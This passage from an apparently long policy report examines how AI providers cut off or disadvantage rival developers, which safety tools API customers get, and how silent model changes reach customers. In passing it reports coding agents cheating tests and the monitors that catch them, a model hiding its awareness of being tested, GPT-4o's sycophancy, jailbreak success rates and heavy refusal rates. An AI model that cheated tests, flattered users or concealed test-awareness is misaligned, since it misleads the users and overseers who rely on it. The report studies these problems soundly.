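An admission under oath is stronger evidence than a general appeal to safety, but this one concerned xAI, not Cursor, which had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years. OpenAI had sold Codex alongside Cursor for more than a year without ending the contract. The difference was Cursor's new owner, as in the Windsurf case. That counts against the simplest commercial explanation, that OpenAI wanted to remove a rival coding tool. A commercial motive is still possible, because the sale made Cursor, which already had a competing application, part of a company that competes with OpenAI in foundation models.

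The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement strengthens the protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. OpenAI said technical progress by the two companies made the agreement possible. *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, adds that the whole GPT-6 family will be available in Grok Build.

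If the new protections work, OpenAI could have dealt with the risk of copying without cutting anyone off, though threatening to do so may have helped it obtain those protections. OpenAI presented Astra as new to Cursor in its announcement, so Cursor's users apparently had no access to it until then.

Anthropic, by contrast, kept supplying Cursor after the sale, even though Cursor was now part of the same company as the xAI engineers Anthropic had blocked in January. OpenAI had its own history with Musk's companies, so the two providers' positions differed. But Anthropic's decision shows that a provider with a competing coding product and a strict competition clause could accept SpaceX as a customer.

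### WhatsApp and the June 2026 suspension

Companies that control a route to users can also shut out rival AI products. In October 2025, Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business interface, through which companies exchange messages with their customers. From 15 January 2026, AI companies could no longer use the interface to offer general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, though an airline could still use a chatbot to answer questions about bookings. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in WhatsApp. Meta argued that the rival assistants strained systems it had designed for other purposes.

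The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Meta in December 2025. In February 2026, it told Meta its preliminary view that the exclusion broke EU competition rules and threatened serious and irreparable harm to competition, and it proposed interim measures. It has since issued an interim order, which temporarily protects rivals while the investigation continues but doesn't settle whether Meta broke the law.

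Three months' notice was long compared with the notice given in the AI cases. OpenAI lost a way to reach people, but ChatGPT still ran on the same model with the same safeguards, so OpenAI's earlier safety tests remained valid. A developer that loses its foundation model, however, has to replace the part of its product that it had tested for safety.

Customers can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to competition. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its newest models after a US government order. Ambient Advantage's *SpaceX's $60B Cursor Acquisition, Copilot Cowork Goes Live* (2026), a business newsletter, described the order as stopping Claude Fable 5 in the middle of its launch. Anthropic lost sales of its best model, so it is not plausible that it meant to hurt its customers. Still, a developer that had just moved its product to Fable 5 had to find a replacement,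 much as Windsurf had a year earlier. A tested backup model would have helped in both cases, but a rule against self-preferencing would not have helped in this case, because the order did not favour Anthropic's own applications.

### How a cut-off could make a product less safe

Before releasing a coding assistant, a careful startup measures how the model behaves with the startup's own instructions and tools. It might count how often the assistant obeys commands hidden in a downloaded file, or deletes something without asking. It then decides which actions need a person's approval. The measurements apply to one combination of model and product, so the startup has to repeat them when the model changes.

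Suppose the startup's assistant encounters 10,000 hidden commands a month and the old model obeys 0.1% of them, which means 10 successful attacks. If the replacement obeys 0.5%, there will be 50, even though the startup hasn't changed its own code. If it obeys 0.05%, there will be 5, and the forced switch will have made the product safer. The startup can't know which will happen without testing. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs to run about 3,000 realistic test attacks without a single success.

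A computer can run 3,000 attacks in a few hours, but other parts of the work take longer. A startup might need three days for automated tests, a week to adjust its instructions and permissions and test again, and two weeks to try the new version with a small group of users, so one full round would take 24 days.

| Case | Notice | How much of this schedule fits |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's engineers, January 2026 | None reported | Nothing |
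| Windsurf, June 2025 | Less than 5 days | The automated tests |
| Anthropic's standard terms, without a suspension | 30 days | One full round |
| OpenAI's notice to Cursor, August 2026 | 76 days | Three full rounds |

The short notice given to Windsurf and its search for replacements are on the public record. Tests of one model don't cover another, so they have to be repeated after a switch. But no one has published a comparison of Windsurf's safety before and after June 2025, so any claim that its users were worse protected is an inference. The effect may have been small for users who kept the same Claude models through another supplier. It would have been larger for those who moved to Gemini, if Windsurf had not already tested Gemini thoroughly. Cursor's case is not evidence of harm from a forced switch, because Cursor kept its access to existing models.

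The provider has little financial reason to allow time for testing. Anthropic's terms require customers to judge whether the model's answers are suitable for their use, and Google makes its customers responsible for choosing appropriate safety settings. So when a provider forces a switch, the customer has to pay for the new tests, and if it skips them, the customer's users bear much of the risk.

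Fear of losing access could also discourage customers from reporting flaws. A useful report on a failed safeguard may include a startup's instructions to the model, a record of what its assistant did and an explanation of what users were trying to do. The provider would learn a lot about a competing product from these details. Under a clause as broad as Anthropic's, the report might also draw attention to a breach that the provider had so far ignored. The startup might instead fix the problem in its own software and say nothing, leaving the provider's other customers exposed.

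This last step is the weakest in the argument. There is no public example of a developer that kept quiet about a flaw because it feared being cut off, although such silence would be hard to detect. Developers also have good reasons to report flaws, since often only the provider can repair the model. Anthropic's terms treat a customer's requests and answers as confidential and restrict what Anthropic may do with them, which should reduce the fear somewhat. Researchers could test the idea by surveying developers to see whether those that compete with their provider report fewer flaws than those of similar size that don't.

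### Can developers simply switch?

The usual reply is that developers can protect themselves by using several models, as many already do. Cursor offered models from several companies before SpaceX bought it, and Windsurf could turn to Gemini within days. Developers also have to retest whenever their usual provider releases a new version, so a well-run company should have automated tests ready. For such a company, a forced switch is like an upgrade, except that it comes at a bad time and the company might not have chosen the new model.

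Being able to switch suppliers protects customers less when the other suppliers also compete with them, as in coding, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell their own agents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), Europe's cloud switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off.

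After the planned cut-off, programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by opening their own OpenAI accounts, paying standard prices, and giving Cursor their API keys (the codes that identify a paying account). Much of Cursor's earlier testing would have remained useful because the model would have been the same. But *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that several of Cursor's features depend on access that Cursor itself arranges, and a personal key can't reproduce them.

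Personal keys can also split responsibility for safety. OpenAI said it usually relies on custom contracts with large partners to make sure an integration is safe at scale. With personal keys, thousands of programmers would each have had their own agreement with OpenAI, and any data storage terms Cursor had negotiated would not automatically have covered them. Answers from OpenAI's models would still have appeared inside a SpaceX product, so the cut-off would have reduced the opportunity for copying without removing it.

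Open-weight models offer the strongest protection against a cut-off, because another company can't force the developer to switch models and repeat its tests. But a startup with two engineers may lose more safety by giving up a provider's classifiers and misuse monitoring than it gains from reliable access to a model.

A developer could instead keep its main provider and maintain an open-weight model as a backup. The backup needs its own tests and permissions to be useful in an emergency, and the developer must rerun the tests whenever it changes the product. This roughly doubles the testing work, which Cursor could easily afford but many small companies could not. The backup can be less capable than the main model if the developer limits it to tasks it handles safely until a better replacement is ready.

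Some developers respond to this dependence by acquiring a foundation model or joining a company that has one. Wu expected the block on Claude to speed up xAI's work on its own coding tools, and Cursor was training a model with SpaceX before the sale. A company that controls its model can't be cut off by a competitor, and it can retrain the model when it finds a flaw. But it takes on safety work its supplier used to do, possibly with less experience. Once it sells access to the model, it also has the same conflict of interest towards its own customers.

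For companies that remain customers, the length of notice may matter more than a right to permanent supply. A minimum notice period would give them time to test a replacement while leaving providers free to choose their customers. It would need an exception for attacks and legal orders, when a provider may have to act the same day. Suspected copying is harder to handle, because every extra week of access gives a dishonest customer more material to train on. In its notice to Cursor, OpenAI compromised by keeping existing models available for 76 more days and withholding the newest one.

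## Which safety tools outside developers get

A customer that keeps its access to a model may still have fewer safety tools than the provider's own product teams. OpenAI and Anthropic run some safeguards on all traffic but build others only into their own apps, so outside developers have to build substitutes or do without.

| Tool | In the provider's own apps | For API customers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for the most dangerous requests | On | On |
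| Fallback to a weaker model (Claude Fable) | On by default, with a notice | Off until the developer sets it up |
| Raw reasoning traces | Hidden from users, open to the provider's researchers | Hidden |
| Probes that read the model's internal activity | The provider runs them | The provider runs them, but customers can't query them |
| Age prediction and parental controls | ChatGPT has both | Developers build their own |
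| Crisis handling | The app adds its own instructions | The model's training, plus whatever the developer adds |

### Classifiers and free filters

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company has checked API traffic for hazardous information since GPT-5. Its help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes further automated checks in ChatGPT, Codex and the API. OpenAI has a strong reason to protect its rivals' products with these checks, because an attacker whom ChatGPT refused could otherwise use a competing app that runs on the same model.

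The penalties are harsher for API customers. If a developer labels each request with a code identifying the user, OpenAI may suspend only the user responsible when it detects suspicious cybersecurity activity. Otherwise, it may suspend the developer's whole organisation, so a startup with 20,000 users could lose access to the model because of one of them.

These classifiers cover a few severe dangers. Developers need their own filters for harassment, sexual content and much else, and several are free. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the company's Moderation API, which scores text for different kinds of unsafe content so that the developer can decide what to block. Google's Gemini API has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. In Google's documentation for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, all four were off by default, so a developer who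 changed nothing got only the protections that are always on, such as those against child abuse material.

OpenAI also publishes the weights of a safety classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard. The developer writes a policy in ordinary language and gives it to the classifier along with a message. The classifier then decides whether the message breaks the policy and returns its decision and reasoning. A games company could write a policy that allows players to talk about killing monsters but flags a player who talks about wanting to die. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI first developed this approach for its own use. Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard are also open-weight safety classifiers.

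A provider that wanted to keep every safety advantage from its rivals would not give such tools away, and once a company has downloaded the weights, the provider can't take them back. A developer using the tools still has to pay for computing and find someone to write and test the policy.

### What happens when Claude Fable 5 flags a request

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with new classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and some work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company prioritized broad coverage over precision to launch sooner. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that more than 95% of sessions were unaffected. The unaffected share is probably much lower for a security or biology product. Amazon tells its cloud customers, in AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, to handle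 refusals as "a primary response path" because Fable 5.1 refuses far more often than earlier Claude models.

When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, the app normally sends the request to a Claude Opus model and tells the user. The help page Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* adds that users can turn this off, in which case the conversation pauses. In the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason, such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how developers can switch fallback on:

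1. The developer's software sends the request to Fable with a list of up to three other models.
2. If a classifier flags the request, Anthropic tries the first model on the list, then the next if that one also refuses.
3. The response names the model that answered. If all of them refuse, the developer gets a refusal.

By August, developers could also choose a default setting that uses Anthropic's recommended models, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

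This control is useful to many developers. A startup that has tested its assistant only on Fable may prefer a refusal to an answer from a model it hasn't tested. A person using the Claude app can read the notice and decide whether to trust the answer, but there may be no one to do that when an agent works overnight.

The default also makes refusals easy to miss. Anthropic returns a refusal as a successful response, not an error, and the response is empty if the classifier acts before the model has written anything. Suppose a startup's security scanner sends 1,000 files to Fable and lists the problems in each answer. If Fable refuses 30 and the scanner checks only for errors, those 30 files will look clean. Anthropic has documented the format, so a careful developer can avoid this, but Claude Code handles refusals without any work by its users.

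In June, Anthropic didn't offer its automatic retry to developers who used Claude through another company's cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. These developers could use Anthropic's software library to retry from their own side, but the library supported this in only five programming languages. Developers who used Ruby or PHP had to write the retry themselves.

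Both groups can therefore get either behaviour, and the difference is who does the work. The disadvantage is small for a company with several engineers and larger for one with none to spare.

### What developers lose when providers hide the reasoning

Providers mostly hide raw reasoning traces from everyone outside the company. Aesop Academy (2026) reports that Fable 5 gives API customers only a summary, and only if they ask for one. If a customer tries to make the model repeat its reasoning in its answer, Anthropic blocks the request without any fallback. Google replaced Gemini's full traces with summaries in 2025.

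When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it gave its reasons for not showing users the model's unedited reasoning. They included user experience and competitive advantage, since a rival can use the reasoning to train its own model, a practice called distillation. OpenAI also gave a safety reason. It wanted to monitor the unedited reasoning, so it did not want to train the model to keep that reasoning polite and within its policies, but it also did not want users to see reasoning without that training. A company that publishes its models' reasoning has a motive to tidy it up, and the reasoning may then reveal less about what the model is doing.

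A developer that monitors its own agents loses a good source of warnings if it can't read their reasoning. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers tested ways to catch a coding agent cheating, for example by making tests pass without doing the task. A monitor that could read the reasoning caught about 95% of the cheating, compared with about 60% for one that saw only the agent's actions and outputs. How well a summary of the reasoning works depends on whether it keeps the sentence that reveals the plan to cheat.

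Even the full reasoning trace is incomplete. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, writes denser reasoning than earlier models and doesn't always mention in that reasoning that it seems to be in a test. Anthropic's researchers could detect this by examining the model's activations (the numbers it computes while it processes text), which outside developers can't see either.

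Anthropic also uses activations in its safeguards. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) checks every request to Claude Opus 5, and a second model examines whatever the probe flags. This protects API customers' products from some misuse, but a startup can't ask for a probe that warns when its own agent is about to delete files without permission. It could build one for an open-weight model, whose activations it can read.

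A provider could also run the monitor itself and send the customer only a warning, which would reveal little to anyone trying to copy the model. OpenAI already lists "misalignment monitoring" among the safeguards it applies for developers. A provider could also show the reasoning traces to selected customers. In 2025, Anthropic invited customers who needed the full reasoning from its Claude 4 models to contact its sales team.

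### Teenagers and people in crisis

In September 2025, OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if OpenAI sees signs that the teenager may be in serious danger. In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting which users are under 18, based on signals such as account age and the times of day they are active, and applying stricter rules to those it predicts are minors.

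OpenAI could not simply extend this system to the API, because it relies on account histories that the developer holds. OpenAI does, however, give developers guidance on users under 18. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) turned OpenAI's Under-18 Principles into a prompt and tested it on 18 chatbot APIs from 12 model families, so other developers can easily reuse the principles. But the prompt tells the model that the user is aged 13 to 17, so a developer must first find out the user's age.

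Google's API terms in 2025 barred customers from building apps aimed at people under 18 or likely to be used by them, while Google offered its own Gemini app to teenagers and, through Family Link accounts, to younger children. The rule has a plausible safety reason, since Google can supervise those accounts in ways it can't supervise a customer's app. But it also kept developers that relied on Gemini's API out of a market Google was entering.

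The clearest example of a safety fix that reached the provider's app first is in crisis handling. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model did worse than earlier ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely solved the problem by changing claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions that the app adds to each conversation, and said it was working on a training fix for later models.

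*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic adds no such instructions to API requests. API customers therefore didn't get the fix automatically, but they could copy it because Anthropic publishes the app's system prompt. OpenAI and Meta don't publish theirs. A company that makes a mental health app would probably check the published prompt, but a games company might not think to, even though a child could tell a character in the game about suicidal thoughts.

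### Comparing apps with APIs

In March 2026, Cantor and colleagues measured this kind of gap by putting 30 questions related to suicide to five models. They asked each model each question 100 times through the company's app and 100 times through an API, which produced 30,000 responses. Clinicians had already rated how risky it would be to answer each question. A language model then judged whether each response answered the question directly, and it agreed with human reviewers on 96% of a sample.

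Overall, 77.4% of API responses were direct, compared with 62.2% in the apps. For the questions with the highest risk rating, the figures were 24.8% and 4.6%. The item-level results show how much this varied by company:

| Share of direct answers | Very high risk, API | Very high risk, app | High risk, API | High risk, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.2% | 5.8% | 61.4% | 40.6% |
| Claude | 48.2% | 0% | 95.4% | 60.6% |
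| Gemini | 15.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 85.2% |
| Grok | 43.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% | 17.6% |
| Llama | 16.7% | 0.2% | 80.0% | 37.8% |

On the riskiest questions, the average gap between app and API came from Claude, Grok and Llama, whereas ChatGPT's app gave direct answers more often than its API did. All five models refused the three most blatant questions almost every time through both the app and the API. The gap came from three other questions, which asked for facts that would make a particular method more lethal.

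A direct answer is sometimes the safer one. A user who reports having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice needs a direct answer, and Grok gave one every time through the API but never in its app. Crisis referrals are a better sign than directness of a real safety gap between apps and APIs. Among direct answers to the two riskiest groups of questions, 73.9% of those in the apps included a referral, compared with 64.4% of those from the APIs.

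Cantor and colleagues used the APIs without a system prompt, so they measured what a developer starts with. They expect products with their own instructions to fall somewhere between the API and app figures.

Results from longer conversations are less consistent. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. The API version also showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as encouraging delusions. With ChatGPT-5, the gap was much smaller, and the API version behaved better than the app. OpenAI had described both API models as equivalent to the ones in ChatGPT. The app could also pass sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which the researchers could not test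 through the API.

In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tried to talk chatbots into producing harmful content over several turns. They succeeded in 62% of attempts on ChatGPT's API and 38% on its app, but the app mostly used a smaller model, so its extra safeguards may not explain the gap. For Gemini, the rates were 62% on the API and 67% on the app. Nearly all attempts on Claude failed on both its API and its app, so an API can be well protected.

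*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 sensitive statements led to moderated answers 18% of the time on both the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, compared with 13% through ChatGPT's API and 9% through Gemini's. These figures rely on the judgments of another language model, which agreed with the human reviewers on fewer than half of the moderation comparisons.

APIs do better than apps on some measures. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models and found less hostility through the API. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that API versions were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average, which is evidence against a general policy of giving API customers a worse model.

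The suicide study is the strongest evidence that a developer who adds no safeguards can have a less protected product than the provider's own app. It doesn't suggest that providers intend to harm rivals. A bare API lets developers set their own rules, and a company that trains crisis counsellors may need answers that a public chatbot should withhold. The studies also compare the provider's app with a bare model. It would be more useful to compare the app with finished products that customers have built on the model.

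### Trusted access

A classifier that blocks attackers also blocks many defenders because their requests look much the same. Providers deal with this through trusted access, relaxing some restrictions for customers after checking who they are.

Anthropic makes this split with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anyone can buy Fable, but Anthropic first offered Mythos, which doesn't have the same cybersecurity and biology restrictions, to vetted organisations that protect critical software. About 40 organisations had access to Mythos's predecessor in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). On ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can develop attacks, Mythos 5 scored 78% and Opus 4.8, the model Fable falls back to, scored 40%. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also describes a verification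 programme that reduces the restrictions on Opus and Sonnet models and that the company planned to extend to Mythos.

OpenAI chose to vet more customers and give them access in tiers. By August it had two tiers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives verified defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cybersecurity guardrails, and Daybreak Red gives them a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary model and 2% for the Blue version. Removing the system-level guardrails made almost no difference, presumably because the model had also learned in training to refuse these requests. A security startup therefore needs Red access for this kind of work.

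OpenAI also lets approved security companies build these models into products for their own customers. It started a partner programme for this in June (Axios, *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, 2026), and by August the approved companies included CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. These companies have long records and large compliance departments. A new company may be just as trustworthy but find it harder to prove, and the provider judging its application may sell a competing security tool.

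### Provider products that run on restricted models

On 21 August 2026, Anthropic moved its code scanner, Claude Security, to Mythos 5. Any company with a Claude Enterprise plan could then use Mythos to search its code for security holes, even if Anthropic would not sell it direct access to the model. Anthropic argues that the main danger comes from direct access, where a user can steer the model towards an attack. Claude Security customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, and cannot ask Mythos for anything else.

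This is a good reason to offer a dangerous model only through a narrow product, but it doesn't explain why the product should be Anthropic's. A rival scanner could restrict its users in the same way. Anthropic accepts this, since it said in the same announcement that it was working with partners to build Mythos into their security products. But their versions were "coming soon", while Claude Security had the model that day.

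Such a head start could leave a rival's customers less safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude Security finds 90 of the 100 security holes in a program, and a rival that still has to use Opus finds 70. The rival's customers are left with 20 more undetected holes until the rival gets access or they change scanners. The real gap could be small, because ExploitBench tests how well models exploit flaws, and a model can be good at finding flaws without being good at exploiting them. The head start also protects Claude Security's customers sooner, so a rule that made Anthropic wait for its partners would leave those customers exposed for longer.

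*Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, an August 2026 article by 龙 based on reporting by The Information, claims more broadly that Anthropic and OpenAI may weaken a public model on dangerous tasks but need not do the same when they use the model in their own applications. Claude Security fits that description, but Claude Code doesn't, because Anthropic applies Fable's classifiers and fallback there too. The article also reports a prediction by some investors, who have warned developers that Anthropic may keep its best technology for its own products.

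### Apple and parental-control apps

Apple faced a similar conflict when it launched Screen Time, its own tool for limiting phone use, in September 2018. Over the following months, it removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded screen-time and parental-control apps, according to an April 2019 analysis by The New York Times and the data firm Sensor Tower.

Apple said its reason was security, not competition. Several of the apps used mobile device management, a technology that lets companies control their employees' phones. It could give an app's maker access to a child's location, browsing history and email accounts. Apple argued that a consumer business should not have that much control over a private phone.

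The risk was real, but Apple had let parental-control apps use the technology for years, and it began removing them around the time it released a competing product. In June 2019, it changed its rules to let them use the technology in limited cases, as long as they didn't sell or share the data. If that condition was enough to protect children, Apple could probably have imposed it without removing the apps first. After a complaint by the security company Kaspersky, Russia's competition authority found in 2020 that Apple had abused its dominant position, and later fined it about $12 million.

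Some families lost protection they had chosen. Unlike Screen Time, several of the removed apps worked across iPhones and Android phones. Other families may have been safer without an app that collected so much data about their children, and there is no good measurement of the overall effect.

In 2021, nearly three years after launching Screen Time, Apple released an interface that lets competing developers use its controls. A parent picks the apps to block, and the developer's software receives only coded tokens for them, so it can enforce the limit without learning which apps the child uses. Similarly, a provider-run monitor that sends developers only warnings would let them benefit from checks on a model's hidden reasoning without seeing the reasoning itself.

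## How customers learn that a model has changed

A developer will know to repeat its safety tests only if it learns that the provider has changed the model or the software around it. The developer can't rely on the model's name for this, because a provider can change much of what shapes an answer without changing the name.

### What a model name covers

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, separate changes to the model itself from changes to the system around it. They count an undisclosed change to a safety classifier as a silent update even if the weights stay the same. For a customer who requests a snapshot by name, the layers differ as follows:

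| Layer | Example of a change | Does the snapshot fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | More training makes the model more agreeable | Yes |
| System instructions | The provider's app tells the model to write less | No, but API customers write their own |
| Classifiers | A stricter filter blocks more security questions | No |
| Routing | More requests go to a weaker model | No |
| Default effort | The model reasons for less time before answering | Not always, but developers can set the level themselves |
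| Serving software | A faster way of calculating slightly changes the choice of words | No |

Anthropic is unusually clear about what can change behind a model ID. In *Model IDs and versioning*, it promises to keep a model's weights and configuration the same for as long as the ID exists, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the rules for picking the next word) can change. It says an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause if a stable model starts behaving differently.

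Providers have a good safety reason not to freeze classifiers for the life of a model snapshot, because attackers keep finding new ways around them and a frozen classifier would leave known holes open. Providers need to make these changes quickly, but they could still tell customers about them afterwards.

### Versions, notice and retirement

Anthropic used to put a date in each snapshot's name, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and offered a shorter alias that moved to the newest snapshot. Since the 4.6 generation, the names have had no date, but each still refers to a single snapshot, and an updated version gets a new name. The undated names are easy to mistake for aliases. Abraham and Bucknall give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias, although under Anthropic's rules it is a snapshot.

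| Provider | Names that stay fixed | Names that move | Minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every model ID | Short aliases for models before 4.6 | 60 days for public models, in its 2025 policy |
| OpenAI | Dated snapshots | Undated aliases such as gpt-5 | 6 months; 3 for specialised versions; as little as 2 weeks for previews |
| Google | "Stable" models, which "usually don't change" | Names ending in "latest", with 2 weeks' notice by email | 2 weeks for previews |

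OpenAI makes an exception to its notice periods for safety and compliance problems. GPT-5 customers got exactly six months' notice. But on 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave only three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4.1 and two GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027, though none of these looks like a specialised version or a preview. Shutting down a model also shuts down any versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples). A developer that fine-tuned one to refuse certain requests will have trouble training a newer model to do so, because OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning.

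Google often redirects requests for one model to another. On 6 May 2025, it released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and began sending it requests for the 25 March preview, so even customers who requested the model by its dated name got a different one. According to Google's change log, the company announced on 26 February 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro Preview would shut down on 9 March, 11 days later. It then redirected requests for that model to version 3.1. In October, it redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a stable model that had been on sale for eight weeks. The log contains no earlier warning of that change, though Google may have emailed customers.

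Gemini 2.5 Pro customers got more notice, but Google's messages were more confusing. On 18 September 2026, Google said the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. On 2 November, it announced that requests to 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December (Releasebot, *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). Developers therefore had 29 days, enough for the 24-day round of tests described earlier. Gemini 4 Argon customers got 14 days' notice that their requests would go to Gemini 4 Carbon, enough for automated tests and a week of adjustments but not for a trial with users.

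Google Cloud, which sells Gemini models through a separate service, typically returns an error when a customer requests a retired model. The error interrupts the product, but the developer notices at once. Redirecting the request to another model keeps the product running, but the developer may never have tested that model. For a hospital's records assistant, an hour offline could be safer than a week on an untested model, while a crisis helpline might prefer the redirect.

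Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on how well they disclose changes. All nine used dated or versioned model names, but only five documented a name that customers could pin, and only two published a central list of the snapshot behind each alias. OpenAI scored 23 points out of 37, Anthropic 20 and Google 18. One person scored the providers and another checked the evidence, so small differences in score mean little. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one described in the provider's safety evaluation. EU documentation duties may help, but they don't clearly define which changes count.

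### Who hears first

Providers' own product teams get new models early. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company started tuning Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before releasing the model, and it does similar work before each release. Launch announcements often quote customers who have already tried the model, so some outside developers get early access too. Providers rarely publish who gets this access or how long before launch.

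There is no public evidence on whether first-party teams also hear earlier about changes to classifiers, routing or serving software under an existing name.

A head start on a new model mainly gives the provider a commercial advantage. An outside developer can keep its users on the old snapshot while it tests the new one, so the head start doesn't have to make anyone less safe. The risk is that competition will cut this testing short. If Claude Code offers the new model on release day, a rival may decide it can't wait 24 days and release its own version after three instead.

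Early access doesn't guarantee a good result either. While preparing for Opus 4.7, the Claude Code team added an instruction to keep answers short. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing, but broader tests later showed that it lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%.

Retirement dates can also favour the provider's own app. In November 2025, OpenAI gave API customers about three months' notice that it would retire chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version of the GPT-4o model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI had not set a date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. Other versions of GPT-4o stayed in the API, so the disadvantage to API customers was small.

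### Four changes and how they came to light

| Change | Products affected | Who noticed | Time until the provider explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o becomes sycophantic, April 2025 | ChatGPT | Users and OpenAI staff | 8 days |
| Bugs degrade Claude's answers, August–September 2025 | Claude apps, Claude Code and the API | Users | 35 days |
| Three changes to Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK | Users | 50, 28 and 7 days |
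| Fable 5 returns with stricter filters, July 2026 | Probably all products using Fable 5 | Anthropic announced it | Apparently none |

The times run from the start of each change to the provider's first detailed account of it.

The clearest safety problem was the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

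Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But the launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, the other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April without announcing it. By Sunday the company knew there was a problem and changed ChatGPT's system prompt as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

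ChatGPT received several major updates under the name GPT-4o after May 2024. Developers who had pinned a dated snapshot were better protected from these changes than ChatGPT's users, because a snapshot's weights don't change. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models.

Pinning a model version did not protect customers from Anthropic's bugs a few months later. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that one bug affected a small share of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and became more common from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Opus 3. The company published these dates on 9 September and a technical report on 17 September.

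The first bug sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to the technical report. The model's weights stayed the same throughout. Anthropic said that it never deliberately lowers quality because of demand, and that detailed reports from users helped it find the bugs. Quality fell in Anthropic's own apps as well as in its customers' products, which fits an accident better than an attempt to weaken rivals.

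In spring 2026, the problem was mostly in Anthropic's own products. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking had made the program seem frozen. It told users about the change in the app and reversed it on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March, it released an update meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug instead deleted it at every later turn, so the agent kept acting without the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. The instruction to write less was in effect from 16 to 20 April.

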